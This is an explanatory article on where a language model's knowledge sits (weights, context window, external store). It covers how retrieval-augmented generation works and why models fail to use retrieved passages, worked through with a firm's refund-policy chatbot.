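# Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Weight-Based Memory: Where a Language Model's Knowledge Sits and Why Context Memory Fails

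## Where a language model's knowledge can sit

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can use a fact either because training put the fact into its weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into a prediction, or because the fact is stated in its current input. Knowledge in the weights is weight-based memory, and knowledge the model has only because it is in the input is context memory. A fact can also sit outside the model in an external store, such as a set of documents, notes or a database, which the model can't use until something fetches text from it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a widely used way to fetch this text, searches the store for passages relevant to a question and places them in the input before the model answers.

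Suppose a firm has a handbook of 5,000 documents, which holds about 100,000 separate facts and runs to 5 million tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average a little less than an English word). One fact, the refund period, has just changed from 30 days to 45. An employee asks the firm's chatbot, "How long do customers have to return an item?" To answer correctly, the model needs either weights that training has already updated with the new period or an input that contains it. The corrected document can sit in an external store, but a program must then find the right passage among the 5,000 documents and copy it into the input or use it as training data.

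### Tokens, weights and the context window

Before a model reads a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of possible tokens, called its vocabulary. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to Serret (2026) in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 8,192 numbers, and from then on works only with vectors. Models cut text differently, so the number of words in a given number of tokens varies. With the current tokenizer from the AI company Anthropic, a million tokens hold roughly 555,000 words, according to the company's model page *Claude Fable 5.1*, compared with about 750,000 words for its older models. At the newer rate, the handbook comes to about 2.8 million words.

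The weights get their values in training. The model reads a passage and predicts the next token, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. After many such steps, the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. Answering a question ordinarily makes no lasting change to the system (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Learning in Transition*), so the weights go out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026 with training data that stopped in June. If the firm changed its refund rule in July, the new rule could not be in the model's weights even if the firm had published it on the open web, and most firms don't publish their handbooks.

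The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of the company's developer documentation, describes it as a "working memory", as opposed to the data that the model learned from. The model's own response counts towards the limit too. The arithmetic is visible in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for a model from September 2026: a window of 1,050,000 tokens, made up of at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Models overview* gave all four models of its latest generation a window of 1 million tokens, from the small Haiku 5.5 to the large Fable 5.2. The firm therefore can't paste in its whole handbook, which is five times too long. (Nor does a text that fits always get used well. Anthropic's own documentation warns that accuracy falls as the token count grows.)

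### How a model reads its input

Most language models today are transformers, the standard architecture for large language models according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A transformer passes token vectors through a stack of layers, and in each layer a step called attention lets a token use information from the tokens before it.

Attention works like an approximate database lookup. The model multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. An ordinary database returns the value whose key matches the query exactly. Attention instead scores the newest token's query against its own key and the key of every earlier token, then returns a mixture of all the values, weighted towards those whose keys score highest. Each score is the dot product of the query and the key (the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers),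 divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector to keep the scores in a sensible range.

A function named softmax turns the scores into the proportions of the mixture. For scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the share of token j is

share of j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

so every share is positive and all of them together make 1. Say the input contains the sentence "Customers may return an item within 45 days", and the model is about to write the number in its answer. Suppose the newest token's query scores 4 against the key of "45", 2 against "days" and 0 against "item". (The scores are invented, and a real model would score every token in the input.) Softmax gives "45" a share of 86.7%, "days" 11.7% and "item" 1.6%, and the mixture consists mostly of the value of "45".

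If an outdated page with the 30-day rule is added and its "30" scores 3.5, the share of "45" falls to 57% and "30" gets 34%, although the correct sentence has not changed. Because the shares must add up to 1, every extra token reduces the others' shares, usually very slightly. The 57% is not the probability that the model answers correctly, since a real model combines many such lookups. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 lookups, known as heads, that run in parallel and can pick up different kinds of relation between tokens.

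A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the keys and values of tokens already read never change. The software that runs the model can therefore compute them once and store them in a key-value (KV) cache. Without the cache, the software would have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. It can discard the old queries because, as Serret explains, they affect later predictions only through the keys and values they helped produce.

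Context memory is physically stored in the KV cache. When a document is in context, the cache holds key and value vectors for each of its tokens in every layer, and the model attends to these vectors when it processes each new token. The cache grows with every token, which is much of the reason long inputs take so much memory and compute.

### Weights, context and external store compared

Training stores knowledge in the weights, but not each fact in its own location. Teaching the model the 45-day rule means adjusting weights that it also uses for everything else. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a common hypothesis that the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention steps, store facts, while attention reads the input. Experiments that interfere with particular feed-forward layers damage the recall of facts, though the division isn't strict.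 The model doesn't need to search for knowledge in its weights, because they take part in every prediction. That knowledge lasts until the model is trained again, and it is hard to remove.

The refund period can't be looked up in the weights, so the practical check is to ask the model closed-book, with no documents in the input. Even that can mislead. Training fixes often repeated material well and rare facts poorly, and one firm's refund rule is a very rare fact. A model that has learned nothing about the firm may still answer "30 days" because many shops have that rule, and before the firm's rule changed, the guess would have looked like knowledge.

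Writing to the context takes no training. Whatever enters the input is available immediately, including the question, a pasted document, a search result, and the model's own earlier replies, but it lasts only as long as it stays in the input. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the input for each new turn contains all the previous turns, which the model in effect rereads. Providers extend this lifespan a little; Anthropic, for example, sells storage of an already processed prompt for five minutes or an hour. On its paid plans, Claude summarizes earlier messages when a conversation approaches the context limit, according to Anthropic's help page *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* Replacing a long history with a shorter summary is called compaction, and any detail the summary omits is no longer in the context. Anyone who can see the input can read exactly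 what the context contained.

That holds for the text but not for the cache computed from it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats internal states of this sort as a fourth place, even when a system has moved them to disk, because they belong to one particular model and are difficult to inspect or edit fact by fact. In *Learning to Remember* (2026), Han, Yu and colleagues instead group KV caches with the weights, since both are internal to the model. Their own comparison shows that this category has to cover everything from a cache that lasts one session to a permanent edit of the weights. Zhang and colleagues count the cache as context memory. This is the most useful choice for the question of what a model knows and for how long, because the cache contains nothing that the input text and the weights don't already determine, and it is normally discarded when the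 session ends. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), another survey, uses the same division into weights, context window and external memory.

An external store is by far the easiest of these to keep correct. To correct the refund policy, for example, someone just edits its page. A page stays until someone deletes it, the store can grow without the model growing, and the firm can record who changed what and decide who may read it. Han and colleagues rate external memory strongest on tracing the source of knowledge, access permissions and records of deletion. They rate their weights-and-caches family weakest on auditing and deletion.

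The model sees only what a search returns from the store. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a search index as memory only when what it returns reaches the model and reproducibly affects the output. A correct refund page that no search returns has no effect on any answer. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term "functional forgetting" for cases where a record is intact but has fallen so far in the search ranking that the system no longer finds it.

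An external store can affect an answer only through the context or the weights, and it usually does so through the context. Claude's "projects" feature, for example, uses RAG to load only the relevant content into the window. Training the model on the documents instead leaves a copy of their content in the weights, and that copy doesn't change when someone edits the originals.

Zhang and colleagues say that a passage fetched by RAG has a "dual identity". It comes from the external store, but once it is in the prompt it is also context, with all the weaknesses of context. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* still calls it external, because that is where it persists. The dual description is more helpful for finding out why the chatbot said 30 days, because the search may have missed the new page, or it may have found the page and the model failed to use it. Zhang and colleagues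 recommend measuring the search before measuring how well the model uses the results, since a model can't make up for the wrong document by reading it carefully.

### The terms "parametric" and "non-parametric"

Much of the literature calls knowledge in a model's weights, or parameters, "parametric memory" and knowledge in an external store "non-parametric memory". The terms come from the paper that gave RAG its name, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). In that paper, the parametric memory was the weights of a text generator with 400 million parameters, and the non-parametric memory was a searchable index of Wikipedia passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues credited earlier systems with combining the two, so they named and popularised the approach rather than inventing it.

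They also ran an experiment similar to the refund case. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked the same system who held each of 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands in between. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the indexes swapped, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The weights were identical throughout. The system was tiny by present standards and made many mistakes even with the matching index, but its answers clearly followed the documents.

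The system still drew some answers from its weights. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. So a RAG system's answer can come from the passages, the weights or both, and a reader may not be able to tell which from the answer alone.

To find out where the rule sits, Zhang and colleagues propose turning off retrieval and tools, starting a fresh session, and asking again. If the firm's chatbot still reliably says 45 days, the rule is in its weights. If it says 45 only when the rule is somewhere in the input, and the answer depends on the input's length and where the rule appears in it, the rule is in context memory. If the answer depends on a search returning a page that the model can cite, the rule is in the external store. The new refund period is a better test question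 than the old one because few models would guess 45.

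## How retrieval-augmented generation puts documents into the context window

Because the handbook doesn't fit into the context window, a RAG system has to pick out a small part of it for each question. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the 5,000 documents into chunks of, say, 500 tokens, which makes 10,000 chunks. A neural network called an embedding model then turns each chunk into a single vector, a list of perhaps 1,024 numbers. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The system stores the vectors in an index, a data structure for quickly finding the ones closest to any new vector.

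When the employee asks how long customers have to return an item, the system embeds the question too and scores each chunk by the dot product of its vector and the question's vector. It then takes the k highest-scoring chunks, here ten. With a large index, the system finds the top chunks approximately, without scoring them all. Lewis and colleagues searched 21 million Wikipedia chunks of 100 words each this way.

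Embeddings are good at matching paraphrases but worse at matching exact strings such as product codes, so many systems also run a keyword search. The usual formula, BM25, scores a chunk by how often the question's words occur in it and gives rare words more weight. A hybrid search merges the two rankings. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each of the best 50 or so chunks and reorders them. The embedding model compresses each chunk into one vector without seeing the question, so it can miss matches that the reranker catches. Running the reranker on all 10,000 chunks would take too long.

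Finally, a program combines an instruction, the ten chunks and the question into a prompt. The chunks total 5,000 tokens, a thousandth of the handbook. The model reads them through attention, just as it would read text the employee had typed, and writes the answer.

### The formula of 2020 and today's practice

The original system did something different at the last step. Lewis and colleagues had the model read each retrieved passage separately, together with the question, and then averaged the resulting predictions. If x is the question, y an answer and z a passage, the formula is

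p(y|x) ≈ sum over the retrieved z of p(z|x) × p(y|x,z)

Here p(z|x) is the weight the search gives to a passage (a softmax over the dot products, as in attention), and p(y|x,z) is the probability that the generator writes y after reading that passage. Suppose the search returns the new refund page, an outdated copy and a page about shipping. With invented numbers:

| Passage | Search weight | Probability of "45 days" | Product | Probability of "30 days" | Product |
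|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New refund page | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.540 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| Old refund page | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Shipping page | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.556 | | 0.355 |

The system answers "45 days" because the search gave more weight to the correct refund page. If the two pages' weights were swapped, it would answer "30 days".

A variant takes the weighted average separately for each token, so different words of an answer can come from different passages. When it generated a quiz clue about Hemingway, the weight shifted to one document for "The Sun Also Rises" and to another for "A Farewell to Arms". After the first token of each title, the document weights evened out, apparently because the generator could complete the title from its own parameters.

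The formula also let Lewis and colleagues train the search without labels showing which passages were right. Training on questions and answers raised the weight of passages that made the correct answer more likely. They adjusted only the generator and the part that embeds questions, because changing the document embeddings would have meant recomputing the index.

Today's practice is to paste all ten chunks into one prompt and have the model compute a single prediction, p(y|x,z₁,…,z₁₀), instead of summing over chunks. The search scores determine which chunks are included, and perhaps their order, and the model's attention then weights them. This lets the model combine a refund rule in one chunk with an exception in another, or use the dates on two pages to identify which is out of date. But it also removes the limit on how much a bad chunk can influence the answer, whereas the shipping page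 in the table can't add more than 0.1 to any answer. *RA-DIT* (2023) used an intermediate approach to stay within the context window. It put one chunk in front of each copy of the prompt, ran the copies in parallel and mixed the outputs by relevance.

### Putting retrieved text somewhere other than the prompt

Pasting text into the prompt was only one of several ideas. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced kNN-LM, which brings in the retrieved knowledge at the very end, in the output probabilities. The system runs a trained model over a text collection once and stores an entry for every token: the model's internal vector for the preceding text, and the token that came next. While writing, it looks up the stored vectors nearest to its current one (1,024 of them in the experiments) and turns the tokens that followed into a probability distribution.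 Then it mixes:

p(y|x) = λ × p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y|x)

Suppose the neighbours give "45" a probability of 0.9 and "30" a probability of 0.05, while the model alone gives them 0.05 and 0.6. At λ = 0.25, the best setting when the stored text resembled the training text, "30" is still more likely, with a probability of 0.46 against 0.26 for "45". At λ = 0.65, the best setting for adapting the model to a new kind of text, "45" is more likely, at 0.60 against 0.24.

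The method worked surprisingly well as a substitute for training. Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia scored 19.59. With a store of about 3 billion tokens, the same model scored 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. But the store only suggests next tokens, and the model can't reason about the sentence a suggestion came from because it never reads that sentence.

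RETRO, introduced by Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, brings retrieved text in partway through the network. It searches a database for passages similar to each 64-token stretch of text, and a small separate network encodes the passages it finds. Extra layers in the main model then use cross-attention to read the encoded passages, with queries from the text being written and keys and values from the retrieved text. With a database of nearly 2 trillion tokens, a search took about 10 milliseconds. At that scale, RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, with 25 times fewer parameters.

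Fusion-in-Decoder stays closer to the method of Lewis and colleagues. In *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) had the encoder, one half of the model, read each passage separately with the question. The decoder, the other half, attended to all the encoded passages at once while it wrote the answer. The encoder's work therefore grows in proportion to the number of passages rather than its square, and the system could take in 100 of them. Going from 10 to 100 passages raised accuracy by 3.5% on Natural Questions and 6% on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. Models that read all passages in one prompt often gain very little from extra ones. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) points out that the order of the passages doesn't affect Fusion-in-Decoder's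 answer. On Natural Questions, a version with 770 million parameters and a keyword search over Wikipedia got 44.1% right, against 36.6% for a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters.

These designs had advantages, but prompt insertion became more common, mostly because it doesn't require changing the model. *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for it, reporting large gains from placing retrieved documents in front of an unchanged model's input. The paper also noted that this works for someone who can reach the model only through an API, the interface through which a provider rents it out. A firm that rents a model can send it text, but it can't add cross-attention layers and usually can't see the internal vectors that kNN-LM needs.

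Context windows also grew, which made room for more retrieved text. The kNN-LM experiments used a model that read 3,072 tokens at a time, so ten handbook chunks wouldn't have fitted. Fusion-in-Decoder's 100 passages, at up to 250 tokens each, would now fill at most 2.5% of a million-token window. The firm can also give the same text chunks to next year's model, whereas a kNN-LM store holds the internal vectors of one particular model and is useless to another.

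### Agents that run their own searches

In the pipeline described so far, the system searches once, with the employee's own words, before the model does anything. An agent, a model that works in a loop and calls tools, can do the searching itself. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this change as control over when, what and how to retrieve. If an employee asks about returns, an agent might search for "return period", search again for "refund policy 2026" because the first page is two years old, and open the whole document instead of one chunk.

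Coding agents can search without an index, often by using grep, a command that lists every line containing a given string. According to *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), a plain pipeline of grep and reading has matched full agent systems on software engineering tasks. Search results don't all have to enter the context, either. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) compared grep with vector search inside commercial coding agents, with the results either printed directly into the context or saved to a file that the model opens separately. Whatever the agent reads still enters the context window, and several rounds of searching can add much more than ten chunks.

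### Failures before the model reads anything

The simplest failure is a missed passage. The employee writes "send back", the page uses the phrase "refund window", and the search ranks the chunk eleventh. Even a good modern search misses some passages. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a test about the size of the handbook, built from 2,642 pages of the Minecraft Wiki cut into 11,612 chunks. Its hybrid search put the chunk containing the answer among its five results for 91% of the 700 answerable questions.

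Chunking can also separate text that belongs together. If one chunk ends with "Customers may return an item within 45 days" and the next begins "except sale items, which they may return within 14", a search can return the rule without the exception. The model then confidently gives the wrong return period for a discounted coat. RETRO partly guarded against this by storing each chunk with the text that followed it in the original document, and both the chunk and its continuation improved the model's predictions.

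For some questions, no single passage contains the answer. Answering "How many of our policies mention a 30-day limit?" requires checking all 5,000 documents. If 60 of them mention one and the retriever returns ten chunks from ten documents, the model sees at most ten of the 60, and nothing in the prompt shows that the rest are missing. An agent with grep can list and count every file containing "30 days", but it will miss a policy that says "one month".

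There is also a limit that no amount of tuning can remove. A single-vector search can return a given set of chunks only if some query vector scores all of them above all the others. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers, d, a vector needs if every possible set of k documents out of n is to be the top k for some query. They required a safety margin: the lowest-scoring relevant document must beat the highest-scoring irrelevant one by at least 2γ, with all vectors of length 1. Then

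d ≥ ln C(n,k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof compares two different sets, each containing a document that the other lacks. The first set's query must score the first document at least 2γ higher than the second, and the second set's query must do the reverse. Two document vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows as the radius to the power d, so there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d queries. Each set needs its own query, so the number of sets has the same limit.

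For the handbook, with n = 10,000, k = 10 and γ = 0.1, the bound is 33 numbers. Embedding models commonly use 1,024 to 4,096, so the bound isn't a problem for the firm. It becomes one at web scale, where 10 billion documents and k = 1,000 raise the bound to 7,137. The bound is also only a minimum. When Weller and colleagues let an optimiser set the vectors directly using the right answers, it needed more than 18 numbers to cover every pair among 100 documents, while the theorem's minimum is 4. Extrapolating from such runs, they estimated that 1,024 numbers are enough for every pair among about 4 million documents.

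Weller and colleagues' experiment with real embedding models is more alarming than their theorem. The LIMIT dataset has 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X", each with two correct answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100. On a version with only 46 documents, the best models got fewer than 60% of the correct documents into their top two. Vectors of twelve numbers are enough for those 46 documents if an optimiser chooses the numbers, so a lack of dimensions can't explain the failure on this version. BM25 came close to a perfect score, but its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items with synonyms ("spectacles" for "glasses"). Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents in its input, answered every query correctly.

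Later work supports the view that the poor results on LIMIT reflect a failure of learning. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the best achievable embeddings need a dimension that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) finds that embedding models also perform far below what their document vectors allow on realistic benchmarks. It proves that learning to embed queries well can be computationally hard for a broad class of algorithms, even when good query vectors exist. For a firm with 10,000 chunks, a weak embedding model is much more likely to be the problem than too few dimensions, so it makes sense to add keyword search and a reranker.

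### How much of the error is the search's fault?

Two numbers, recall and accuracy given the passage, account for most of what a RAG system gets right. Recall is the share of questions for which the search returns the needed passage. Then

accuracy = recall × accuracy with the passage + (1 − recall) × accuracy without it

The last factor isn't zero, since a model can still answer from its weights or guess.

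The 27 models tested by Thakur and colleagues averaged 68.5% accuracy with five retrieved chunks and 24.3% with none. Retrieval recall was 91%. If the models did as well after a missed search as with no search at all, then 68.5 = 0.91 × a + 0.09 × 24.3, where a is the accuracy with the right passage in the context window, and a is about 73%. A perfect search would therefore have added only four or five points, and 27 points would still have been lost in reading. The assumption could be wrong, because near-miss passages may mislead a model or happen to contain the fact. But even if the models never answered correctly after a missed search, a would be only about 75%. Many of the models were small, so the best current models surely lose less in reading.

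The split changes what is worth fixing. At a recall of 91%, work on the search has little left to win. A firm whose search finds the right chunk half the time should leave the model alone and repair the search. (Raising k is the cheap way to buy recall, though each extra chunk is also one more thing to confuse the model.)

### When a passage contradicts the weights

Suppose the search works and puts the 45-day refund period in the prompt, but the weights favour the more common 30 days. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, or more exactly a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from an inter-context conflict, where retrieved documents disagree, as the old and new refund pages would, and from an intra-memory conflict, where the weights produce different answers when the same question is worded differently.

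Earlier models varied a lot in how often they adopted a document's errors. In *ClashEval* (2024), when the model's own answer was right and the document wrong, Claude Opus adopted the document's error 31% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. When the document was right and the model wrong, both followed the document about 90% of the time.

More recent models almost always follow the document when nothing else interferes. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) took 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put one false sentence before each, such as a wrong director for a film. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 99.1% of the time. These rates overstate how often the sentence overrode something the model knew, since with no document GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly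 and Claude 52%. But on the third of the questions with the most famous subjects, both models still gave the false answer 98.7% of the time.

Two changes to the set-up made models less likely to follow the false sentence. In one, the model first answered the question by itself, and then the user presented the false sentence as a new source. Claude's rate of following it fell to 85%, with 95% for the most obscure third of subjects and 72% for the most famous third. The other change, to the instruction, had a much larger effect. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6% of the time and Claude 8%, while the open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 still did so 51% and 71% of the time. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. So deference to the document seems to be largely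 a default that a line in the prompt can switch off, at least for single invented sentences. Real documents are longer and messier, and Jeripity Venkata cautions that the results may not carry over to working RAG systems.

The firm wants its refund chatbot to defer to the handbook over whatever the weights hold about shops in general. The same deference makes the chatbot vulnerable to anyone who can plant a document in the document store. However, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context persuades models least on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that this predicts resistance better than how famous the fact is. A refund period changes over time, but the weights hold hardly anything about one firm's rule, so the chatbot probably has little stored knowledge that would make it resist the handbook.

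Conflict also does less harm when the task is mostly to restate the passage. *Task Matters* (2025) found little effect on tasks that need little knowledge and substantial damage on tasks that need a lot. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) asked models to write text from structured data, some of it false. With Kimi K3 as judge, the texts about false data scored only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as judge, the gap was three to four times as large. That is still small, but the difference between judges is a reason for caution about studies that rely on one model to grade another.

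An employee would also want to know that there was a disagreement. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested five models and found that GPT-5.4 mentioned the disagreement most often, with the other four well behind. Gemini and two open-weight models noted the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. When a model notes the conflict only in its reasoning, someone who reads just the answer would not know the model had noticed it.

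### When the passages do not contain the answer

A search for the top ten chunks always returns ten, whether or not any of them helps. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if the information in it supports a plausible answer. That answer doesn't have to be true, so the outdated refund page, which supports the answer "30 days", is sufficient on its own. The old and new pages together are sufficient if they carry dates, but insufficient if nothing shows which one is in force.

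Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts by this definition (it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 hard cases) and used the labels to sort the answers of several models from 2024. With insufficient context, the larger models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly, partly from knowledge in their weights and partly by luck on yes-or-no questions. When models failed despite having sufficient context, they usually gave a wrong answer rather than declining. Models also declined less often when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, though some of that drop is expected because retrieval made many of the questions answerable.

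To test how models respond when they should decline to answer, Thakur and colleagues wrote 300 questions about things that the Minecraft Wiki documented only after the cut-off date of their search corpus, such as copper horse armour. Most of the retrieved passages were about related things. The models correctly declined 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% of the time with five retrieved chunks. A typical failure was to deny that the item existed. One model, given passages that listed only older kinds of armour, answered that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item" and would give 0 points, when it actually gives 4. A chatbot with an outdated index could fail in the same way when a customer asks about a returns scheme introduced last week.

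Models have more trouble noticing that an answer is missing when the retrieved passages are related to the question. When *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gave three models five irrelevant documents, they noticed that the answer was missing in 94% to more than 99% of cases. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models that were told to decline when the evidence was lacking. The instruction worked when the passages lacked the answer but failed when a plausible wrong answer replaced the right one, which is unsurprising because a model has little basis for rejecting a false passage that looks like a true one.

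Letting a model search more can make it less likely to admit that it can't answer. When Thakur and colleagues let models ask for up to two more rounds of retrieval, the rate of correct admissions fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. One model correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. The kind of search also seems to matter. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), agents using strict keyword search refused 82.8% of questions whose supporting passages the experimenters had removed, compared with 76.7% for agents using hybrid search. The keyword agents also gave fewer wrong answers, 8.3% compared with 12.8%. The proposed explanation is that a keyword search can return nothing, which is a clear sign that the fact isn't there.

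Joren and colleagues used a separate small model to decide whether to let an answer through, based on the main model's stated confidence and a check for sufficient context. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions the system answered by 2–10%. Training the main model itself to decline is less selective. Thakur and colleagues found that Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained this way, declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it started from. But it also attempted only 43.6% of the questions that could be answered from the wiki.

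## Why models miss information in the middle of the input

Even when the search finds the right passage, the model may fail to use it, partly because of where the passage sits in the input. Many models answer less accurately when the needed passage is in the middle than when it is at the start or the end. Researchers call this the position effect, or "lost in the middle". The refund chatbot, for example, could answer "45 days" with its ten chunks in one order and "30 days" with the same chunks in another.

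### The experiment of 2023

The phrase comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions from Natural Questions and gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens with each question. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, which a search system had ranked as highly relevant to the question but which did not answer it. The researchers then moved the answer passage through the list and left everything else unchanged. For comparison, they also asked the questions closed-book and with the answer passage alone. With 20 passages, the models answered these percentages of questions correctly:

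| Model | Closed-book | Answer passage alone | 1st of 20 | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 88.3 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3 | 76.1 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 83.4 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the passage with the answer moved from first place to tenth of 20. With that passage in tenth or fifteenth place, the model did worse than with no documents at all. The prompt probably contributed, because it told the model to use only the search results. If the model missed the right passage, it was supposed to answer from the 19 wrong ones instead of its own weights. The other three models knew less to begin with, and the passages helped them at every position.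 Claude 1.3's accuracy differed by only about four points between its best and worst positions, so the effect varied widely between models even in 2023.

These inputs were short, at about 3,000 tokens for 20 passages. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a window four times larger scored within 0.3 points of the standard one at every position, so a larger window did not by itself help the model use what was in it. (Even in first place, the answer passage was much less useful than when it was alone. That loss comes from adding text at all, which is the length effect.)

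Liu and colleagues tested whether the accuracy curve was U-shaped because models had learned to favor the top of search results, which are usually sorted by relevance. The curve kept its shape when they shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. It also kept its shape when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, which made the task easier and raised every model's accuracy. GPT-4, tested on 500 of the questions, was more accurate than the other models but still did worse when the answer was in the middle of the input.

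"Lost in the Middle" also used a key-value test with almost no natural language. Each model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them, which requires only exact matching. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect. Some of the other models did badly on the longer lists, again mostly when the pair they needed was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy with 300 pairs (about 15,000 tokens) fell to 45.6% at the worst position.

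Fine-tuning a raw model into an assistant doesn't seem to be the cause. MPT-30B already had a U-shaped curve before this training, with a gap of nearly 10 points between its best and worst positions, compared with about 4 afterwards. Model size mattered more. Among the Llama 2 models, the one with 7 billion parameters favoured only the end of the input, while those with 13 and 70 billion favoured both ends. One small replication ran a compressed Llama 2 7B on the 10-passage questions, with the answer first, fifth or last, and also found a dip in the middle, though the curve was shaped more like a tick than a U.

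In 2023, Liu and colleagues also tested a realistic pipeline, in which a search returned a set of passages and any number of them might contain the answer. Going from 20 passages to 50 raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude 1.3, although the larger set contained the answer noticeably more often.

### How the architecture favours the two ends

The causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to later ones, gives early tokens an advantage that grows with every layer. Suppose an input has three tokens, and each splits its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token's vector contains only itself, the second token's vector is half the first token and half itself, and the third token's vector is one third of each. In the next layer, the third token averages these three vectors. The first token is in all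 of them, so its share of the third token's vector rises from one third to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or about 61%.

The vector of the last token matters most, since the model predicts the next token from it. In this toy network it has the following make-up:

| Network | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 layers | 79% | 18% | 4% |
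| 2 layers, each keeping half of the old vector | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the drift towards the first token doesn't depend on attention being spread evenly. In a network made only of attention layers, with mild limits on the size of the weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text. Trained models don't behave like that, and they left the mismatch as an open problem.

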